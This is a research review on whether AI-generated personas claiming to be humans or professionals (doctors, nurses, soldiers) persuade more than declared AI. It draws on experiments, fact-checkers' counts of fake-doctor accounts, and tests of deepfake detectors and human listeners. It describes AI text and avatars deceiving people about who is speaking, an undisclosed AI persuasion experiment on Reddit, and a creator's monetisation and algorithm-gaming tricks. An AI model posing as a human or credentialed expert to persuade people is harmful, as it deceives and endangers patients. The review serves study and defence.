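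Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points with the declared AI and 13 with the supposed human, and hardly changed in the control group. The supposed human reduced confidence by 5.88 points more than the declared AI did (95 percent interval 2.58 to 9.17). The researchers had predicted the opposite because they thought people would be less defensive with a machine, which has no social standing and can't look down on them. Instead, participants found the declared AI less neutral and more threatening to their freedom to decide.

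The lead was similar for all three occupations the partner claimed. None of them gives a person special knowledge of viruses or vaccines, and two of the supposed partners were still in training. The experiment therefore shows an effect of seeming human, not of profession. It didn't include a supposed doctor, who might have done better than the student, or might have done worse because these participants already rejected what most doctors had told them about vaccination.

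The size of the lead is less certain than the interval suggests. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who were told their partner was human but doubted it. The reported statistics imply that about 180 remained in that group, so the exclusions removed nearly a third of it. Nobody in the AI group was excluded for suspicion, because those participants had been told the truth. Removing sceptics from only one group can undo the balance that random assignment creates. Those who remained may have been more trusting in general, and easier for anyone to persuade.

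The researchers acknowledge the problem. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief. They differed in gender, but adjusting for gender did not remove the effect. The researchers did not measure how easily people were deceived.

By a rough calculation, including the 87 doubters would reduce the lead from 5.9 points to about 4 if they lost about 7 points of confidence in the conspiracy theory, as people did with the declared AI. If their confidence did not change, the lead would be about 1.7 points. It would disappear if they had become about 5 points more confident. The exclusion may well have exaggerated the advantage, but it probably did not create all of it. The lower figures are more relevant to someone operating a fake persona, since some of any audience will be suspicious.

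Gallegos and colleagues ran a similar check. When they excluded 86 people who had not accepted the label, the human expert's lead over the AI grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. The remaining readers could have been more credulous, or the label could have had no effect on the people excluded because they didn't accept it.

Ballot and colleagues also changed more than the stated author. They gave the supposed humans backstories and delayed their replies to suggest typing. One backstory was about training journalists to discuss complicated topics, which may have made the partner seem unusually fair-minded. The AI wrote in a casual, human-like style in both groups, which may have seemed odd to participants who were told it was an AI.

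### Doctors, nurses and health authorities

Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, separately varied whether an argument's stated source was human and whether it was an expert. They showed 199 British people invented dialogues in which one person shows another an argument, for example in favour of "Celunova", a fictional stomach medicine. They attributed the argument to an AI, an AI trained on medical data, "an average UK citizen" or a medical doctor. For arguments about finance and politics, an analyst replaced the doctor. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the second person was to be persuaded.

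| Stated author | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Average citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| AI trained on the subject | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |

On health, changing the stated author from an AI to an average citizen added 15 points, and changing it from a citizen to a doctor added fewer than six more. In all three subjects, the gain from a human label was about two or three times the further gain from an expert label. None of the experts' leads over ordinary citizens was statistically significant. But with roughly 50 people for each label, the confidence interval for the doctor's lead would run from about −2 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful advantage.

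The doctor's small lead is surprising, because a medical title should matter most when the medicine is unfamiliar. Perhaps participants were poor judges of what would persuade somebody else. They did not say whether they believed in Celunova themselves, and the patient was fictional, so there was no real change in how a patient felt to measure. People in the pilot had rated the expert labels as significantly more reliable than the ordinary ones, but this did not lead to a clear advantage in predicted persuasion.

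In one experiment, people rated health advice as more credible when it was attributed to a human nurse than to an AI. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 Americans advice that supposedly came from a registered nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The scenarios included questions about eating eggs with high cholesterol and going to hospital with chest discomfort. The advice averaged 3.53 out of 5 for credibility when attributed to the human nurse, 3.13 when attributed to the AI nurse and 3.21 when attributed to ChatGPT.

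The human nurse scored higher than the AI nurse by the equivalent of ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference was only about five points when participants said whether the patient should follow the advice. Because the human nurse was both a person and a professional, neither difference can be attributed to her occupation alone.

Calling an AI a nurse did not make its advice more credible, even though the description mentioned training on medical data. The extra medical training in the experiment by Teigen and colleagues had hardly helped the AI either. The effect of an occupational title may depend on the audience believing that a person holds it, as the Ipsos survey of trust in doctors and chatbots also suggested.

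People who thought they understood their own health better than doctors do, or who preferred home remedies, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18), and there was no such correlation for ChatGPT.

Advice that matched common expectations averaged 3.46 for credibility, while surprising but accurate advice averaged 3.12. This gap was nearly as large as the one between the human and the AI nurse, so a fake nurse who recommends something surprising may lose as much credibility as she gets from her title.

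Institutions can also lend credibility. According to *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (2026), people endorsed corrections of health misinformation more when they came from a health authority than from a chatbot. The researchers partly attribute the gap to human accountability and institutional legitimacy. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025) describes how people preferred AI-written vaccination messages to those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when they didn't know the source, but preferred the agency's messages when they did. An invented doctor who claims to work for such a body, like "Dr. Sarah Jones" of the World Health Organization, uses the reputation of an institution as well as an occupation.

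In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 100 participants answers from GPT-3, a model now long out of date, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The "Doctor" label raised trust in answers that physicians had judged accurate, but not in inaccurate ones. This experiment also had no ordinary person for comparison.

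### Identities that the text only suggests

An AI model can also take on an identity through what it writes, without a label. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 to write in the language of Democrats or Republicans. They tested the messages, which covered vaccine mandates, deportations and claims that US elections are rigged, on 4,955 Americans.

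Messages in the style of the reader's own party had no significant overall advantage over messages with no role-play. They were about 1.2 points more persuasive when arguing for a position and 1.3 points less persuasive when arguing against one. Some individual issues were exceptions. For example, messages against vaccine mandates were 3.7 points more persuasive in the style of the reader's own party than in the other party's style.

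The experiment provides little evidence about openly claimed identities. The messages never named a party, and readers identified the intended one only 46 percent of the time. An identity can't do much to persuade readers who don't notice it. Likewise, telling a model to write like a doctor doesn't test the effect of telling readers that a doctor wrote the text. The model may use more medical vocabulary, but readers may think a well-read patient wrote it.

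In 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on a popular Reddit forum. One of the identities they invented was a counsellor. The forum's users did not know they were in an experiment and had not consented to it. Goel calls this a severe breach of ethics that also damaged trust between researchers and the public. Inventing a counsellor makes the lack of consent worse, because people may tell a counsellor things they would not tell a stranger.

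The researchers did not publish their results, so the episode gives no reliable estimate of how persuasive the accounts were. Even a high success rate would not have shown how much the counsellor's occupation contributed, unless the researchers had also posted the same comments under an identity without it. The episode does show that forum members can debate an invented professional without realising it.

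### Why the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the comparisons are placed side by side. Differences are in points out of 100, and a positive number means the source named first did better.

| Stated sources | Study | What people reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert and no stated author | Gallegos and colleagues | Own opinion | 1.2, not significant |
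| "Expert" and AI | Boissin and colleagues | Own belief | None detected |
| Human and AI | Ballot and colleagues | Own belief | 5.9 |
| Human expert and fellow respondent | *Artificial Influence?* | Own belief | Expert ahead |
| Doctor and average citizen | Teigen and colleagues | Guess about someone else | 5.6, not significant |
| Human nurse and "AI nurse" | Landrum and colleagues | Credibility of advice | 10 |
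| "AI nurse" and ChatGPT | Landrum and colleagues | Credibility of advice | −2, not significant |

Only two rows compare an expert with a non-expert human. Both favour the expert, but one difference could be due to chance and the other may be partly due to the fellow respondent's stated disagreement. A modest effect of seeming professional would fit all the rows.

Estimates of how much seeming human adds to persuasion are harder to reconcile. Gallegos and colleagues found that text attributed to a human persuaded by 1.0 point more than text attributed to an AI, while Ballot and colleagues found a lead of 5.9 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, which is about two and a half times its standard error. But the exclusions in Ballot and colleagues' COVID experiment could explain much of it. If the excluded doubters had responded like the AI group, the lead would be nearer 4 points,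 and the two results would no longer clearly differ.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when their health is at stake. The guesses about Celunova fit this, since the average citizen's lead over the AI was slightly larger for health than for finance or politics. But the subject of the text can't explain everything. Goel and colleagues found their expert effect across a mix of mostly political beliefs, and Boissin and colleagues found none across a mix of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

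Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024, and Ballot and colleagues used a model released in 2025. In between, many people had seen chatbots make mistakes and read about their dangers, which might explain why the later participants thought the AI was biased. Nobody has tested this by repeating the same experiment in different years. Goel's and Boissin's teams both used GPT-4o and reported their results in 2025, so timing is a poor explanation for their disagreement about experts.

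Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people followed the advice of AI models 83 percent of the time and that of human advisers 65 percent of the time. The human advisers wrote their own messages, so people may have followed the models more often because the models argued better. An AI posing as a human adviser could combine the model's fluency with the advantage of a human label.

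Some of the largest gaps come from experiments that asked how credible or convincing a message seemed, but, as with deepfakes, these ratings can change without a change in beliefs. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports that AI labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited wider effects. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Warning them in advance about AI reduced their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

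Some results don't fit this explanation. Ballot's and Goel's teams measured beliefs and still found differences between sources. Gallegos and colleagues also asked participants how accurate the messages were, and the three groups' average ratings were within about one point of each other.

The labels "expert" and "AI" indicate something about a source's knowledge but little about its motives. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning that ChatGPT was politically biased reduced its persuasion by the equivalent of 8.5 points out of 100, far more than the expert label added to the policy messages.

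Among people who had strongly believed the economic misconception, 34 percent reversed their position without the warning and 22 percent with it. A vaguer notice, that AI models have biases which their makers try to correct, reduced persuasion significantly less. People seem to discount an AI more when they think it is working against them than when they hear that it is imperfect. This result and the fake GP's lead over a discredited witness both suggest that a bad reputation can reduce a source's persuasiveness more than a title can increase it, although neither experiment compared the two directly.

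Most of these experiments had an AI present evidence for a defensible position. Dual-process theories predict that attentive readers of such messages will rely less on the source. Baydili and colleagues describe three studies by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset this effect.

Argument strength does not neatly separate the experiments that found an effect from those that didn't, because Ballot's team also used a model that could tailor its evidence to each person. Argument strength matters more when applying the results to fake doctors, who may have no good evidence to present. The experiments with the misleading article come closest to that situation, but they compared a human author with an AI, not a doctor with a stranger. A better test would attribute the same weak health claim to a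 doctor, an ordinary person and nobody, then measure what readers believe.

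## Fake doctors, nurses and soldiers found on social media

Experimenters have rarely tested weak health claims from AI-generated doctors, but such claims are easy to find on social media. Investigators have listed more than a thousand accounts that use invented doctors, and at least one company that advertised with a fake doctor made millions of dollars in sales. View counts show how often the videos were watched, but not whether viewers believed the speaker or whether looking like a doctor made the speaker more persuasive. In one large sample, invented doctors had far fewer followers than invented healers and grandparents.

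### How investigators find the accounts

Full Fact began with the complaint about the deepfake of David Taylor-Robinson. It searched the same TikTok account and found eight deepfake videos of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England. It then searched other platforms for links to Wellness Nest, the supplement company that the Taylor-Robinson deepfake had recommended, and found apparent deepfakes of others, including the late television doctor Michael Mosley. This kind of search can find fakes linked to one product, but it can't show how common fakes are, because the investigators looked where they expected to find them.

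For Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026), researchers typed "doctor advice" into TikTok and then followed its suggestions of similar accounts. Within a few hours they found 18 accounts with AI-generated doctors. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) describes a similar search on Facebook. The Spanish fact-checkers started with accounts that appeared in users' feeds, then looked for more among those accounts' followers. By late August 2026 they had found 232 accounts and pages with a combined 81.5 million followers.

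Researchers call this *snowball sampling*, because each case leads to others. It uncovers a network quickly but tends to miss accounts unconnected to the first ones. Maldita.es knows of further accounts, so 232 is a minimum. The follower total overstates the number of people following the accounts, since someone who follows five of them is counted five times.

For *1 in 5 top TikTok videos in life-impacting industries are now AI-generated*, staff at the British marketing agency Hallam opened a new TikTok account, to reduce the influence of past viewing, and searched for 25 terms about health, money, education, careers and public information. They collected 1,198 top videos and found signs of AI in 235 of them. The share with signs of AI was 84 percent for "health tips" and 28 percent for "doctor advice". It averaged 40 percent across five health terms, or about 29 percent without "health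 tips".

These figures don't measure the share of fake doctors, because a real doctor's video could have been counted. The reviewers included AI-assisted videos as well as AI-generated ones, and treated even AI-generated music as a possible sign. TikTok objected that Hallam is a marketing agency with its own business interests and that its results misrepresent the platform, according to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*. Hallam does have a business interest, and its report includes advice for brands. That doesn't make its counts wrong, but 25 chosen search terms can't represent a platform where people mostly watch what the feed shows them.

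The most clearly defined sample comes from South Korea, where the Korea Health Promotion Institute, a public body, reviewed the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos on older people's health posted in April 2026. It found that 42 used AI, and that 24 of those featured fake doctors or other experts. Kim (2026) reports in *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* ("Grandma, do you watch health videos on YouTube?") that only six featured real experts.

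Fake experts therefore outnumbered real ones by four to one among the most-watched videos. But this doesn't show that fake experts attract more viewers than other speakers do. If they appeared in 24 percent of all videos on the subject, 24 in the top 100 would be average, and if they appeared in half, 24 would be well below average.

Maldita.es has also counted accounts on other platforms in three reports. *YouTube’s fake doctors* (2026) covers channels in 33 languages, more than three-quarters of them created since January 2025. *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) tracks 25 accounts that claim to belong to doctors. *From WellnessMaddie to Seu Augusto and Monk Chen* (2026) covers AI-generated health advisers of all kinds.

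| Sample | Accounts | Followers | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maldita.es, doctors on YouTube | 1,046 | 23.7 million | 1.84 billion |
| Maldita.es, doctors on Instagram | 25 | 3.6 million | 397 million |
| Maldita.es, all health advisers on Instagram | 250 | 53 million | – |
| Maldita.es, all health advisers on Facebook | 232 | 81.5 million | – |

The two Instagram samples may overlap, and many people probably follow accounts on more than one platform, so adding up the rows would overstate the audience.

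### Why a large audience isn't proof of persuasion

View counts don't measure how many people believed a video. On YouTube, a thumbnail for "Dr Richard Ben" promises that cancer will disappear within 24 hours, but the video is about habits that help prevent cancer after the age of 50. Maldita.es found that the video had more than 430,000 views. Some viewers may have clicked because they didn't believe the promise, while other people may have believed the thumbnail without playing the video, so they weren't counted.

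Comments are also hard to interpret. On Facebook, "Dr Alejandro Gómez" claims that four fruits starve cancer cells and tells viewers to comment "NATURAL" to receive a free e-book. Many did, and one thanked the doctor for his advice. That person seems to have believed him, but most of the others may only have wanted the book.

In Hallam's sample, AI videos averaged 36 percent fewer likes than other videos but 9 percent more shares. People share videos to mock them or warn others as well as to recommend them. The averages also combine health videos with videos on subjects such as investing and exam revision.

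Platforms can give a video a large audience for reasons unrelated to the speaker's profession. Several of the 25 Instagram doctors had more than 200 times as many views as followers, which Maldita.es attributes to Instagram's recommendations. The accounts offered rewards for comments, a common way to get algorithms to show a video to more people. One video, in which "doctor" Huang claims to dissolve kidney stones with coconut water, olive oil and lemon juice, accounted for about an eighth of all 397 million views.

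The Facebook sample allows a rough comparison between doctors and other personas. Of the 232 accounts and pages, the 84 that featured AI-generated doctors had about 10.8 million followers in total, an average of about 130,000 each. The other 148, which featured healers and grandparents, had 70.7 million, an average of about 480,000 each.

The healers' accounts may have been older or posted more often, and a wise grandmother has her own kind of authority. The comparison also measures how popular the accounts were, not whether people believed them. Still, it is evidence against the idea that fake doctors dominate online health advice because they attract people better than any other persona.

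The clearest sign that a title mattered to a viewer comes from a single family. Indicator's *AI-generated doctors are dispensing dubious health advice* reports that a health writer named Coffman told a relative that a video about hydrogen peroxide was quackery. The speaker in the video was "Dr. Valentine", an AI avatar in surgical scrubs with more than 1.3 million followers. The relative replied that Coffman's objections weren't "checking out" and that "this is a doctor and you're not", which made the title one of the reasons the relative gave for believing the video.

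### An invented nurse and invented soldiers

"Emily Hart" was an invented nurse who supported Donald Trump and often posed in a bikini. Her creator, a 22-year-old medical student in India who uses the pseudonym "Sam", explained his methods in KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*. He had seen an AI-generated blonde soldier with a huge following and wanted to copy her success. He chose an American persona partly because Americans tip. Google's Gemini chatbot suggested her name and her profile as a nurse from Buffalo.

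Hart's Instagram account led followers to Fanvue, a subscription site that accepts AI-generated models, where they paid for nude pictures and sent tips of $10 or $20. Fans also bought political T-shirts, according to Mediaite's *Indian man made enough money for med school after tricking dumb Republicans*. Sam said he earned a few thousand dollars a month, according to NDTV's *Emily Hart, top MAGA influencer, turned out to be AI*. Instagram eventually banned the account, according to Moneywise's *An Indian med student says he used AI*.

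One of Sam's tricks shows that views may have little to do with a profession. He showed a picture of Hart in a swimsuit for a split second in a video, so that viewers would replay the video to see it. Instagram apparently treated the replays as a sign of quality. Sam said his videos normally got 200 or 300 views, while those with the trick got 10,000 to 50,000.

Politics mattered too. Sam says he told paying subscribers that Hart was AI-generated, and that some replied that they would support her anyway because she supported Trump. He also made a liberal persona with dyed red hair and a nose ring, but viewers dismissed her as "AI slop". She was less developed than Hart, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of politics, but it does show that a similar method used by the same person could fail with a different audience.

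Jessica Foster, the invented soldier, made money in a similar way. Her first video included a request for comments from straight men who liked army girls, and her account led them first to the subscription site OnlyFans and later to Fanvue. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, found that the OnlyFans pictures appeared to show a real woman who hid her face. OnlyFans told them that the account belonged to a creator with verified identity papers. A week later, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OnlyFans had removed the account for breaking the site's rules. According to Politis' *AI-Generated 'MAGA Soldier' Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*, Meta confirmed that Instagram had removed Foster's account.

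Silverman and Mantzarlis had just found ten such accounts, including Foster's, with nearly 3 million followers in total. Others showed AI-generated policewomen with film stars. What these accounts sold did not require a soldier's expertise or honesty. *AI MAGA Influencer, Service Member Scams Fuel ‘Digital Stolen Valor’ Rise* suggests that some followers stay because a persona reflects their values, whether or not they think she is real.

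Other invented soldiers appeal to pity. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 11 accounts that mainly posted AI-generated American service members during the war with Iran. Many wept as they spoke to parents or partners, and some asked viewers to follow them. The accounts had 174,000 followers and 24.9 million views across TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. Some videos were labeled as AI-generated, but commenters still seemed to think the soldiers were real.

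The least successful of these accounts averaged 628 views, and the most successful averaged 465,127, about 740 times as many. All of them used uniforms, so something else must explain the difference.

It is less clear how the accounts showing weeping soldiers made money, and many didn't seem to be trying to. One crying soldier promoted a shop link, but the link was missing. A Facebook page called "Brave Marine" linked to a site listing maritime jobs, which was registered with a telephone number that investigators had previously connected to fraud. Platforms can pay the owners of popular videos, but Facebook said these pages had not earned money that way. All three platforms removed the accounts after PolitiFact asked about them.

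### Purchases and patients

Evidence of sales is scarcer. On 10 June 2026 South Korea's food and drug ministry announced that it had referred a distributor to prosecutors for using an AI-generated doctor to advertise ordinary food as preventing ageing. The company had sales of 8.1 billion won (several million US dollars), according to The Asia Business Daily's *Distributor Referred to Prosecution for Exaggerated Advertising with AI-Generated Fake Doctor*. The ministry also found 26 companies that had used AI-generated people and images to sell more than 60,000 diet products, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used in Deceptive Diet Product Advertising in South Korea* (2026), though those people weren't necessarily doctors.

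Sales are better evidence of persuasion than views because buyers spend money. But the total doesn't show how many of the distributor's customers had seen the doctor, or how many would have bought the same food from an ordinary speaker. Online sellers can easily test two versions of an advertisement against each other, so some may already know how much a white coat increases sales, but they have little reason to publish the results.

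Advertisers keep using fake endorsements, which also suggests that the endorsements are profitable. Researchers at Reset Tech, which investigates online platforms, found more than 350,000 Facebook ads for 390 unregulated health supplements, according to The Star's *Facebook has a health scam problem* (2026). Some of the ads impersonated doctors, but others used celebrities. Meta said it had removed the ads.

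Doctors in Taiwan have met people who acted on a fake doctor's advice. In *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled*, Chen describes three hospital doctors whose identities scammers have repeatedly used. Patients bring products they bought online to Da-Wen Lu, an eye specialist, and ask whether they should take them. Many people make appointments with the surgeon Jin-Shing Chen to ask where to buy the lung remedies that the fake version of him recommends. He has posted a notice outside his clinic that reads "I do not sell medicine."

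These accounts are the strongest evidence that cloned doctors change behaviour, because patients spent money or made appointments and linked the product to a particular doctor. But they don't show how often this happens, because viewers who recognised the fake had no reason to visit the clinic, and buyers who never had doubts may not have visited either. The three doctors are also eminent, so their personal reputations may have mattered more than their profession.

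The evidence of physical harm is weaker. The two doctors say many of the products seem fairly harmless, such as eye drops that are little more than salt water, although nobody can be sure what is in them. Jin-Shing Chen worries more about patients with cancer or chronic illness who delay proper treatment. He is a specialist describing his own patients, and he gives no figures or individual cases.

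In an April 2026 survey of 645 Canadian doctors, 97 percent said they had needed to counter harm from false online information, according to National Post's *97% of Canadian doctors report having to counter harm* (2026). The survey covered false information of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much of the harm came from fake doctors.

### What clones and invented professionals sell

Clones typically endorse a specific product. Full Fact found that some accounts with videos like those impersonating Taylor-Robinson linked to Wellness Nest with what looked like referral codes, which companies use to pay commission. Wellness Nest denied any connection with the accounts. Full Fact also found a blog that claimed to teach people how to earn money from the company with deepfakes, including how to choose whom to impersonate. In Taiwan, a clone of Jin-Shing Chen promoted lozenges that supposedly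 reverse lung scarring and offered to pay NT$100,000 towards the cost.

Invented doctors sell supplements too, and 16 of the 25 on Instagram advertised products with supposed health benefits. Their owners can also earn money directly from their audience. Maldita.es found YouTube channels that charged members between €1.99 and €24.99 a month, asked for donations or sold health guides for about €8. Factchequeado (2026), a fact-checking partner of Maldita.es, found that 82 percent of a broader group of Spanish-language Instagram personas tried to sell something.

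The account itself can also be worth money. Maldita.es's *Meta is giving its “verified” blue check to AI-generated “doctors” and “healers”* (2026) reports that the people behind one Instagram account thought it could sell for more than €26,000. A buyer can change the persona or the subject. Researchers in Taiwan analysed 74 YouTube channels with AI-generated doctors and found that 15 had abruptly switched from health to subjects such as wars, welfare payments and financial crises. A deepfake of a famous surgeon would be harder to reuse this way.

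Some clones also seem to be used mainly to build an audience. The 18 TikTok accounts that Science Feedback found included doubles of the orthopaedic surgeons Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, who host a podcast together. Most of the accounts didn't openly sell anything, but several had more than enough followers to qualify for TikTok's payments to creators.

### How people expose them

A doctor whose likeness has been cloned can tell people the video is fake. Zalzal and Weening warned their podcast's followers about fake videos of themselves. But knowing the real person doesn't always protect viewers. Taylor-Robinson said a friend's wife had almost believed the menopause clip before her daughter pointed out it was fake.

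Nobody can make the same denial for an invented doctor, so investigators look for inconsistencies. Maldita.es found a Facebook account named "Dra Barbara" whose profile picture said "Dr K. Smith". Some of the Chinese-language channels in Taiwan had permanent account names containing Vietnamese or Polish words. "Dr. Marlon Campbell" began on Instagram as a lemon in a white coat, then became a man with Asian features and later a Black American. Mistakes in a uniform can also expose an invented soldier. Foster's insignia suggested that she was a staff sergeant, a graduate of the Army's Ranger School or a one-star general.

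A real doctor may be behind a false name. Indicator and the German broadcaster NDR exposed a German doctor who used a pseudonym to flood social media with AI-generated health content and sell books, according to Silverman and Mantzarlis. Patients who looked up the pseudonym would have found no such doctor.

Platform rules against impersonation apply more easily to clones of real people than to invented people. TikTok told Science Feedback that it had removed the accounts that broke its impersonation rule. Even so, when the University of Liverpool first complained about Taylor-Robinson's clone, TikTok found no violation. It restricted the videos after he and his children reported them, and banned the account only after Full Fact wrote to the company in September 2025. TikTok blamed a moderation error.

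Meta had given three of the 25 invented Instagram doctors its blue badge, which is supposed to show that it has verified the owner's identity. After Maldita.es published its findings, Meta said it had acted against some of the accounts. TikTok took down examples that The Guardian had flagged from Hallam's research, according to EMARKETER's *TikTok's AI-created health content raises new risks for platform users*.

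After a member of South Korea's parliament raised the problem, Google reviewed 100 videos from 51 channels, Kim reports. It closed 10 channels and deleted their 31 videos, added missing AI labels to 13 videos and stopped another 10 from earning money. The government had imposed no penalties for such content that year, according to Financial News' *Cured by Honey Just Before Dialysis at 67* (July 2026).

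Journalists or politicians prompted all of these removals, but these cases can't show how many fake doctors the platforms stop themselves, because investigators see only the accounts that got past the platforms' checks. TikTok says that, of the rule-breaking content it removed in the third quarter of 2025, it found 99.3 percent before anybody reported it. That figure excludes rule-breaking content TikTok never removed.

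## What detectors and warning labels catch and what they miss

A deepfake detector tests how a video was made. A fake doctor mainly deceives people about who is speaking and how much that person knows, so even a perfect detector would catch only part of the deception. Warning labels don't fully solve the problem either, because viewers who read them still partly believe the video.

### What each tool tests

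*Content-based detection* means deciding from the image, sound or text itself whether AI made or altered it. The detector is usually a model trained on many real and fake examples. It scores each new file, and the operator sets the score at which a file counts as fake.

A *watermark*, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal that an AI generator hides in everything it produces. Finding one is good evidence that a particular generator made the file, but many generators don't add them, so a file with no detectable watermark could still be AI-generated.

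A *provenance record* is a signed note attached to a file, stating where the file came from. The best-known version, Content Credentials, follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VendorBench-100* that watermarks and provenance records both depend on voluntary adoption and offer no protection against the huge amount of unmarked material already online.

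None of these tools checks whether the speaker has a medical licence. If an actor in a white coat used an ordinary camera to record a video promoting a false cure, the file could have a flawless provenance record.

### Accuracy on real-world material

Detectors do much worse on fakes from social media than on the datasets researchers use to develop them. The results below are given either as the percentage of files classified correctly or as *AUC*, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real file. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

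*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on material that circulated in 2024. The best commercial products correctly classified 78 percent of videos, 89 percent of audio recordings and 82 percent of images. Trained human analysts get an estimated 90 percent or more right. Free, open-source detectors did little better than guessing, although they had been almost perfect on their original test data.

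*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and real material that people had wrongly called fake. The best academic and government detectors had an AUC of about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos. Paid tools generally did better but also struggled, especially with video.

More recent tests show the same gap. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that one detector's accuracy fell from 99 percent on a standard laboratory collection to 69 percent on videos from social media. Detectors trained on newer and more varied fakes did better. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which test scores keep rising without a matching improvement on the deepfakes people encounter.

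Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 detectors on 100 images chosen for their difficulty, 79 of them fake. Results varied widely among the five commercial services.

| Commercial service | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 14% |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 10% |
| TruthScan | 35% | 0% |
| Hive | 30% | 0% |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0% |

The false alarms matter because most images online are real. If 100 of every 1,000 images on a platform were AI-generated, Neural Defend would catch about 99 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 14 percent, it would also flag about 129 of the 900 real images, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. The 14 percent figure is very uncertain because it comes from three mistakes on 21 real images. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 36 percent.

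### Three separate questions

The answers to "Was this made by AI?", "Is this person a doctor?" and "Is the claim true?" can differ, as these invented examples show.

| Video | Made by AI? | Is this person a doctor? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's openly declared avatar of a consenting doctor, reading advice she approved | Yes | Yes, and she approved the words | Yes |
| An actor who poses as a doctor and sells a false cure | No | No | No |
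| An unauthorised clone of a real doctor, giving correct advice | Yes | Yes, but he never said it | Yes |
| An invented doctor who sells a false cure | Yes | No | No |

A perfect AI detector would flag both videos that give good advice, but it would miss the actor. A perfect fact-checker would stop the two false cures but leave the clone online. Looking up the doctor's name in a medical register would expose the actor and probably the invented doctor, but the clone would pass because the real doctor has a licence.

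The clone shows that viewers need to know both whether the doctor shown is qualified and whether that doctor said the words. The clone can do harm even when its advice is correct, because whoever controls it can use that advice to win viewers' trust and sell them something later. The doctor may suffer too. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, warns that doctors could be sued over advice they never gave, according to Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem*.

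*From Generation to Detection* (2025) introduces a collection of 34,746 health news articles for testing AI models on two separate tasks, judging whether an article is reliable and detecting whether AI wrote it. Malkoç likewise separates the remedies, recommending that sources be verified to counter false claims in clinical language and that doctors' identities be protected to counter cloned faces and voices.

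### How well people spot fakes

People are poor at recognising cloned voices. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports two experiments with 604 listeners in total. The researchers used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings of each.

In one experiment, listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener said they were the same person about 80 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent when the clips came from two real people with similar voices.

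In the other experiment, listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

A listener's suspicion is weak evidence that a voice is fake. Listeners in this experiment labeled cloned voices AI-generated 60.8 percent of the time and real voices 32.6 percent of the time. If one voice in ten were a clone, a suspected voice would have only a 17 percent chance of being one, by Bayes' rule. These listeners also knew that some of the voices were fake and had heard examples, unlike most people scrolling through videos.

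*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that listeners tend to label voice clones as human. Practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make listeners better at telling them from human voices.

People who know the person or the subject can still be fooled. Axios reports that Sanjay Gupta, a doctor and CNN journalist, said deepfakes of him had fooled some of his acquaintances. The same article describes a study in which most clinicians failed to spot fake X-rays, and a quarter still missed them after being told what to look for.

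It is less clear whether a professional title makes a fake harder to spot. *Fake News Has a New Author, Can You Spot the Lie?* (Xie and Li, 2026) examined how well people identify misinformation in AI-generated health news. According to Baydili and colleagues, the source of the news, its emotional tone and the communication channel all made a difference. But in the fake-witness experiment, introducing the witness as a GP made people believe her more without changing how fake they thought the video was.

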